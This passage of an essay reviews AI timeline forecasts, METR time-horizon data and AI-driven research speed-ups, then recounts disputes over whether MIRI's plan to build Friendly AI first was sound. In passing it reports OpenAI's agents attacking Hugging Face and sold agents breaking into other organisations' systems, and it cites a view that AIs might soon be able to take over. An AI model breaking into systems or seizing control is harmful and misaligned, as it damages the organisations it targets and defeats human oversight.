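Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, they put the 50 per cent date at 2098, which was 56 years later than their date for every task. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so at least one of these dates is a poor guide to what researchers expect.

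Some people who worked on AI risk had changed their estimates before ChatGPT. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, although the wider group of researchers had barely changed their estimates in six years.

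Most people who forecast AI progress have recently underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. He found that superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks may still be right about when AI will be able to do every job.

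The latest survey's date of 2042 is only 16 years away. The tiling problem has already been open for thirteen.

### How METR measures progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure progress in units that make sense outside AI. It pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success p to the time t a person needs:

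p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where b describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes to do it. An agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee might do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project could be much quicker.

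In March 2025 METR found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and they have grown faster since. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a reading of METR's January 2026 update, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, at first used only a little of each company's computing, so companies could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share, the computing used for it can't keep growing much faster than the company's total.

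In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks hard enough to make it fail. If the model can do nearly every task in the set, very different curves fit the results about equally well.

Equal multiples on the chart don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking a person two minutes were almost as hard for AIs as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models got through most of the easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so growth in those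 years looks more impressive than it was, but this doesn't explain the growth since then.

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement than at coding.

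### From a trend to a date

To turn these horizons into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is long enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. His median moved partly because METR's trend was faster, and partly because a new model had impressed him enough to reduce the horizon he thought necessary, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. If horizons doubled steadily every four months, that reduction alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

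The AI Futures Project recognised the weakness. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to estimate how much AI was speeding up programmers and extend that trend.

In November they changed their forecast sharply because of an investigation by METR, whose staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the figure was 1.9. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of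 the acceleration came from using AI. It noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders have little way to test these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

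Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

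Most of Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate, which they read as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The median date in those runs was February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. Progress may therefore be much faster than they thought, or METR's estimate may be too high.

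Others reached similar conclusions with less confidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also reported that Paul Christiano, who had expected AI to advance gradually, now thought AIs might be able to take over within six to twelve months and wanted a pause. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz recounts that Cotra, who now works at METR, thought, based on her colleagues' findings, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

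OpenAI's internal figures give some reason to expect a longer wait. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that by October the company's agents could complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. On real work, the task length at which the agents succeeded half the time was therefore probably no more than a few hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's older tests had stopped working. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

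*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from data like these that forecasters have relied too much on tidy tasks with automatic scoring. Naam calculates that the horizon at 80 per cent reliability on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend suggests. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on METR's chart, but the same figures show rapid improvement at lower reliability. In March the agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long.

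### Why less time hurts theory most

A shorter deadline is a smaller problem for work that people can divide up. Suppose a project includes S years of work that has to happen in order, and P person-years that people can share. With n equally useful researchers, it takes

S + P / n years.

If S is 15 and P is 200, ten researchers need 35 years and a hundred need 17, but no number of researchers can finish in less than 15. An organisation with fifty years could therefore manage with ten people, but one with only ten years could not finish even with unlimited money.

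MIRI had to do much of its mathematics in sequence. Researchers had to find out exactly why agents that rely on proof can't trust their successors before they could say what a better kind of agent would need. Someone also has to find the right definition before anyone can prove theorems about it. Experiments on trained models are easier to divide, since one team can study deception while another studies flattery.

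*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* makes a similar distinction by comparing the Apollo programme with P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Its author used AI systems to make very rough estimates of the work involved. Apollo and the rocketry behind it took more than three million person-years, but a government could speed up such work by hiring more people. Mathematicians have put only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP in 55 years, because few people are able to work on it and nobody knows which new idea it needs.

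The author estimates that AI safety has received between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work so far. He or she suspects that most of the remaining work is more like making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, where people add one precaution after another. If so, extra money and staff could make up for some of the lost time. That would help alignment but do little for the build-first strategy, which relied on finding the theory first.

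A simple model gives a sense of how much a shorter deadline matters. Suppose the theory and AGI each arrive at a random time, independently, with a chance per year that never changes. If the average wait is T years for the theory and A years for AGI, their chances in any short period are in the ratio 1/T to 1/A. The chance that the theory comes first is therefore

(1/T) / (1/T + 1/A) = A / (A + T).

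With T at 50 years, reducing A from 50 to 10 lowers the chance from one half to one sixth.

This treats the theory as a single discovery that could come tomorrow. If it instead needs five discoveries in order, each with an average wait of ten years, the average total wait is still 50 years. But each discovery in turn has to come before advanced AI does, so the theory's chance of being finished first is (A / (A + 10))⁵.

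| Average wait for AGI | One discovery | Five in order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 50% | 40% |
| 20 years | 29% | 13% |
| 10 years | 17% | 3% |

Having to do the work in stages matters little when AGI is far away, but it leaves the plan almost no chance of success when AGI is close, because a single lucky breakthrough is no longer enough.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of MIRI's chances. Nobody knows the average wait for either event, and the two are not really independent, since an insight into intelligence could bring both closer. The chance of AGI per year has probably risen as companies have spent more. The model overstates the plan's chances by ignoring the time needed to build a safe AI once the theory exists, and understates them by ignoring the possibility that an unfinished theory would still be useful. It also ignores whether the company that builds AGI would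 use the theory.

### Whether AI could make up the lost time

If AI is speeding up its own development, it might speed up alignment research too. In the formula, the theory's chance of coming first depends only on the ratio between the two waits, so it stays the same if AI halves both. Suppose the waits start at 50 years for the theory and 10 for AGI, and AI then doubles the speed of work on AGI. If it also makes theoretical work five times as fast, the theory's chance rises from one sixth to one third. If it makes theoretical work only a fifth faster, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

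So far AI seems to help capabilities research more than safety research. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with code and much of mathematics. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, AI models designed new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did well, but they worked on failures that a benchmark or an audit could measure.

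Agent foundations needs both mathematical skill and judgement. An AI that is good at mathematics could quickly prove or refute a conjecture about logical inductors, but choosing the definition of a logical inductor was a matter of judgement. AI help could therefore greatly reduce the time spent on proofs, and the lack of the right definitions could still hold up the theory.

The case for optimism is that AI labour could be plentiful. "How Hard a Problem is Alignment?" suggests that enough AIs of near-genius ability might contribute millions of person-years of work in a few years, although people would still have to supply many of the ideas and do most of the checking. If AI made theorists ten times faster during the last two years before superintelligence, they would do twenty years' worth of work in that time.

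How much time is left depends on how long AI can do good research while people can still control it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of computing for experiments hasn't yet stopped extra AI labour from helping. If the shortage does so later, it would slow the step from automated research to superintelligence and give alignment researchers longer to use the same AIs.

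Companies would also have to give alignment a large enough share of that labour. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any other major area. Growth picked up after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

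## Participants' disputes over whether the plan was ever sound

Wei Dai thinks the build-first strategy was a bad plan from the start and that people could have known this without learning anything new about how hard alignment is. If he is right, the rise of deep learning and the race between companies only revealed a mistake that MIRI had already made.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people who work on AI safety what mistakes the movement had made, and found no consensus. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical arguments, being too insular, and encouraging a race by supporting the leading AGI companies. The first criticism applies to MIRI, but the last applies mostly to people who had rejected MIRI's approach.

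### Objections made at the time

The most useful objections are those written before the plan failed, because any failed plan looks worse in hindsight. In 2004 Wei Dai suggested that MIRI might do more good by putting more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". He also wanted it to study human cognition and plan ways to raise human intelligence once the technology existed. He wrote this eight years before AlexNet, so he was not reacting to deep learning. But he was making a mild suggestion about priorities, and he did not say in this passage that the plan would fail.

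Holden Karnofsky published a critique of MIRI in 2012. According to *What just happened?*, he had first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and didn't take them seriously. He later explained that MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise mattered most to him. He also thought AI would be a tool that gives people information to act on, rather than an agent that acts by itself, and he criticised MIRI for not taking this possibility seriously enough. Richard Ngo, who wrote this account, is a harsh critic of Karnofsky's judgement, so he may have left out some of Karnofsky's better arguments.

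Few experts had examined the plan, so the lack of endorsements was weak evidence about whether it could work. Karnofsky's point about tools was better supported at first, because the first widely used language models mostly answered questions. But companies now sell agents, and in 2026 some of these broke into other organisations' systems.

Karnofsky changed his mind about the danger, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015. Ngo complained that Karnofsky still followed prestige. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million in exchange for a seat on its board. Wei Dai replied to Ngo that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for a small team to try to build a self-improving AI. His evidence was that MIRI had never clearly withdrawn its earlier plan, and that someone who worked there from 2015 to 2017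 had told him MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo thought Wei Dai might be overstating this because he was so intent on showing that people are bad at strategy.

In 2013 Wei Dai publicly challenged MIRI about what would happen if its research succeeded. He pointed to Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, two accounts of ideal reasoning that had once looked very good but later turned out to be incomplete. If MIRI's team produced ideas of that quality, he didn't see how it could become confident enough to build a superintelligence on them.

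At first the only person connected with MIRI who replied was Paul Christiano, who already disagreed with Yudkowsky. A member of MIRI's staff then said that answering criticism of its strategy took an enormous amount of time, and gave the example of Nick Bostrom, who would need about two and a half years to set out perhaps a tenth of the basics in his book *Superintelligence*. Wei Dai thought this was a fair reason to ignore casual critics, but he shared most of MIRI's assumptions and was raising only one or two points at a time. Yudkowsky eventually joined the discussion, and Wei Dai said he was satisfied with the response.

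Another participant argued that MIRI could wait until it knew how hard the problem was before choosing between a small team and a large academic effort, because its mathematics could be useful to either. Wei Dai objected to both options. He thought a small team could not check its own work well enough, and that open academic research would help careless people build an AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also believed that MIRI's research was already bringing AGI closer. The other participant doubted this, because research on how an AI could trust its successors seemed more relevant to keeping its goals stable than to making it more intelligent.

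Wei Dai was probably wrong on that last point, since companies built their systems with methods that drew little on MIRI's mathematics. His doubts about whether a small team could check itself have never been tested, because MIRI never had a design ready to build.

### Five arguments that do not depend on the difficulty of alignment

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, from late 2025, Wei Dai argued that the plan was bad for five reasons: MIRI relied on untested moral philosophy, a small team would have missed some dangers, success would have given a few people enormous power, the public had not agreed to it, and the plan encouraged competitors. He thinks people could have known all this by 2013. One way to test that claim is to imagine that alignment had turned out to be easy, and engineers could reliably give an AI any goal they chose.

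Wei Dai says that MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics", a phrase that echoes the warning to programmers not to invent their own encryption. Metaethics asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. This problem would be more urgent if alignment were easy, because an AI that followed its instructions perfectly would also carry out any philosophical mistake in them. Yudkowsky's proposal that the AI act on humanity's idealised wishes left many moral questions to humanity, but it still depended on a disputed view of why those wishes should decide what the AI does.

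The objection is weaker against the later plan for a limited AI that would carry out a single pivotal act. Wei Dai says he would put less emphasis on metaethics for this plan, although such an AI would still depend on contested ideas about how to make decisions. He also doubts it had a good act to perform, arguing for example that if it melted all the GPUs, people would start making new ones the next day.

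One participant asked why MIRI should defer to professional philosophers if their field rewards the wrong things, but admitted that having good reasons to think everyone else is wrong doesn't show that you are right. Wei Dai worried about how the rest of a team could catch the mistakes of its only philosopher, a question he had once put to Yudkowsky.

His second argument is about what he calls illegible safety problems, which are hard to notice or to explain to the people making decisions. A small team might solve every problem it knew about and still have no good reason to believe it had found them all. A cautious team would then never launch its AI, which would make the plan pointless, and it would be reckless to launch anyway.

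Wei Dai compares this with cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a system is secure, then discovered years later that it was not because the proof relied on a false assumption, for instance about what an attacker could do. A researcher who had spent years working towards MIRI's limited AI answered that experts can still build systems that are probably secure, and that the overconfidence of amateurs does not show that experts can never know. Wei Dai would have been more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers had examined a design over years or decades, as they do with public encryption standards, but MIRI's need for speed and secrecy ruled that out.

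This argument holds even if alignment is easy, because the team would still have to know that it was easy. But Wei Dai's choice between pointless and reckless doesn't account for rivals. Suppose the team believes its own AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a rival is about to launch one with an 80 per cent chance. Launching first would then reduce the risk. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly in *AGI Ruin*, where he was willing to accept a large risk from an AI that was useful enough.

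But the team has to estimate both risks itself, and Wei Dai points out that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless. If the real risks were 60 per cent for the team's AI and 50 per cent for the rival's, the same decision would make a catastrophe more likely.

The argument about power becomes stronger if alignment is easy, because a group that can make a superintelligence do what it wants has more power than any government, while a group that fails to control its AI has none. Replacing the sovereign AI with a limited one made this problem worse. MIRI acknowledged in describing the limited AI that its users could face temptation for as long as they used it, whereas the makers of a sovereign would face it mainly while they were building it. The change therefore made MIRI depend less on moral philosophy and more on the character of the people in charge.

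Wei Dai also argues that most people would not have trusted MIRI to carry out the plan if they had known about it. He compares his view with the Statement on Superintelligence, a public declaration that nobody should build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Scientific agreement would have been easier to reach if alignment had been easy, but a secret project could not have asked for public support.

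The researcher who had worked on MIRI's problems had signed that statement and thought nobody should build AGI. But in an emergency, where someone was going to build it anyway, the researcher thought a team with a real solution might be right to build a safe one first. Wei Dai said he might have been more forgiving if MIRI had told people that nobody should build AGI while it was pursuing its plan, but he could not remember it doing so.

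### Whether MIRI created its own rivals

Wei Dai also argues that the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. According to an article he cites, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Ten years later, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, MIRI's largest donor, at an event Thiel and MIRI co-hosted.

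*What just happened?* quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which draws on an interview with Thiel. Mallaby writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement of DeepMind "meant a lot", and that it was the first company he had recommended to Thiel. But Luke Nosek, not Thiel, became the main supporter of the first investment in DeepMind by Thiel's firm, Founders Fund.

Steven Byrnes says that Wei Dai conflates Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with his decision to tell people how important and dangerous superintelligence would be. Byrnes doubts that Hassabis founded DeepMind because he feared MIRI would succeed first. Because DeepMind chose a very different technical approach, he guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful. If the publicity attracted competitors, Byrnes argues, that is not an argument against trying to build a safe AI, and Wei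 Dai himself asked in 2004 for more publicity about the danger. Byrnes has mixed feelings about the publicity because it probably brought AGI closer but also helped create the field of alignment. He thinks people should generally be told when their lives are at risk.

The introduction to Thiel fits neither description, though the distinction is a good one. Yudkowsky was helping a particular company that intended to build AGI find money, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that depended on finishing before any rival. Wei Dai looked for Yudkowsky's reasons and could not find them. A commenter on Ngo's history suggests that although Yudkowsky had turned to Friendly AI by 2010, MIRI as a whole had not yet given up its earlier enthusiasm for faster progress. That would conflict with MIRI's own account, which dates its turn to safety to around 2003.

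It is also hard to say how much difference the introduction made, since Hassabis and Legg might have found another investor. The introduction is less directly linked to OpenAI, whose founders were reacting to Google's ownership of DeepMind. By then, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a series of conferences on AI risk had brought the subject to wealthy people in technology. Ngo thinks this outreach went badly wrong when Elon Musk and Sam Altman responded by starting another laboratory. One reader replied that drawing attention to AGI will always lead some people to race towards it, and that it isn't clear there was a better way to warn anyone.

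MIRI therefore helped at least one competitor, but there is little evidence that its plan to build an AI, rather than its talks and contacts, made anyone else want to build one. This argument also depends more than the others on alignment being hard. If alignment were easy, the competitors could have made their systems safe too, and encouraging them would have done much less harm.

Wei Dai adds that the plan made it hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money. His post gives no examples, and someone asked him for some. Another critic guesses that if MIRI had worked more on governance, a public statement against building superintelligence might have come a year or two earlier.

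### Comparing a bad plan with the alternatives

Byrnes had understood MIRI's case to be that its plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. If so, critics can't refute it just by listing the plan's faults and have to compare the plan with an alternative. A large international project, something like the physics laboratory CERN, would follow better procedures. But Byrnes expects that Wei Dai's objections would also apply to it, because it would still depend on untested philosophy, overlook hidden problems, put a few people in a position to seize power and endanger everyone without their agreement. He thinks it would probably do much worse than MIRI would have done in 2010.

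This is a strong reply to anyone who would have preferred a different group to build the AI. But Wei Dai would have preferred to slow AI down until people understood the problem better. Byrnes says the disagreement then depends on whether a long delay is possible. He favours trying, but expects any delay to be temporary.

Ngo warns against a similar line of thought, which he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that it doesn't matter much whether they contribute to it, and so bring it about sooner. His main example is Altman's email to Musk proposing a rival to Google, and Yudkowsky's 2001 argument against a ban has much the same structure. Byrnes may be right that nobody can stop AI for good, but if enough people act on that belief, they make even a temporary delay harder to achieve and never find out whether one was possible.

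### Whether MIRI would have stopped

Oliver Habryka defends MIRI mainly by pointing to its willingness to change its mind. He quotes a comment from about 2011 by Carl Shulman, who later helped write "Racing to the Precipice". Shulman said that a main purpose of a small team was to be able to abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Habryka thinks MIRI did roughly this. It did years of confidential research, perhaps in the hope of building an aligned AI, then realised that it wasn't going to work and changed direction.

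After rereading the old discussions, Habryka became convinced that there had been a real debate, in which several people argued for building a Friendly AI and against working on alternatives that now look much better to him. He credits Wei Dai with being right early. But he doesn't think Yudkowsky loses much credit, because Yudkowsky had written that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence. Yudkowsky said he might change jobs if someone found an enhancement technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough.

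Wei Dai is less impressed. He admires Yudkowsky's ability to change his mind and rates it above almost anyone's, but says the changes sometimes took years and often led to another seriously wrong position. His example is the plan for a sovereign AI, which replaced the early plan to speed up AGI. Wei Dai also thinks Yudkowsky was overconfident in philosophy, since he claimed to have solved metaethics and said he would not flinch from trying to solve every philosophical problem in Friendly AI by himself. This criticism is compatible with Habryka's quotation about which project to choose, since Wei Dai's examples are about how sure Yudkowsky was of his answers.

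Ngo defends MIRI's plan by arguing that it "failed gracefully". MIRI began by trying to understand intelligence, and did not spend large amounts of money and computing on systems it didn't understand. When the theory did not work, MIRI was left with some unfinished mathematics and changed its strategy. If the theory had worked, Ngo argues, MIRI would have understood intelligent agents much better and could have made wiser decisions about what to do next.

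MIRI's record supports the first half of this claim. It gave up its main programme in 2020, and nobody has shown that the research gave other companies a dangerous new capability. This may be partly because the research was of limited use. An early contributor, whose work led to the result on cooperation between programs, now says that agent foundations has little connection with the AIs that companies are building. A theory that explained deep learning might have been better for alignment but also more dangerous to publish.

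The second half is much less certain, because the riskiest outcome was a theory that almost worked. A team that has spent years on a design that looks safe, and believes a careless rival is close behind, will find it harder to justify stopping than a team with no results. Wei Dai thinks people were lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas "fell wide of the mark". He believes there was a high chance that MIRI itself would have destroyed the world if those ideas had come closer to working. Nobody can check this or Habryka's more favourable guess about what a careful team would have done.

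The people making these judgements also have something at stake. Ngo now works on agent foundations and admits that this could look like self-interest, though he dismissed the subject for his first five years in AI safety. Habryka has spent years among MIRI's researchers. Wei Dai is defending his own record, and Byrnes was not there at the time. Archived posts confirm that Wei Dai objected early and that Yudkowsky was not certain about his choice of project, but they can't show what MIRI would have done with an AI that seemed ready to launch.

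### Enhancing human intelligence first

Wei Dai proposed instead to increase the number of people with exceptional intelligence, through cloning or embryo selection, and to try to delay AI until those people were old enough to work on making it safe. He did not claim the general idea as his own. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had described raising human intelligence as one possible route to the Singularity.

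Around 2011, Justin Shovelain circulated a document that argued for enhancing human intelligence before building AI. He told Wei Dai that most of the two dozen people he had shown it to agreed or nearly agreed, but little work followed. Wei Dai did not think he was especially suited to the work and believed that Shovelain's effort was gaining support. He suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI discouraged people, but says he has no direct evidence.

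Others in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* explain the idea's neglect differently. One participant remembers telling people in recent years that the idea needed staff and money, and being told that MIRI was surely already working on it. Another says that selecting embryos reminds people of eugenics, takes a long time and offers little to whoever pays for it. But the participant who had tried to interest people in the idea doubts that this is enough to explain its neglect in a community so used to unpopular ideas.

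Byrnes doubts that enhancing human intelligence would have helped. Most of today's geniuses don't work on AI safety, and he thinks they have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. More of them would probably speed up both kinds of work, and enhancement helps only if it speeds up alignment more than AI development.

This could happen if the most intelligent people were also much better at recognising the danger, but Byrnes sees little sign of that. Parents might also select for traits such as a strong concern for the truth. He says the science for selecting such traits doesn't exist yet, and that even if it did, other parents would be free to choose children more like Sam Altman.

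The proposal also had a timing problem. Even if the technology had been ready in 2011, when Shovelain's document was circulating, a child conceived that year would be only 14 or 15 in 2026, still at school while companies were using AI to speed up their own research. Enhancing people first would have worked only if AI development had also been delayed for a long time, and MIRI did not begin asking governments for such a delay until 2023.
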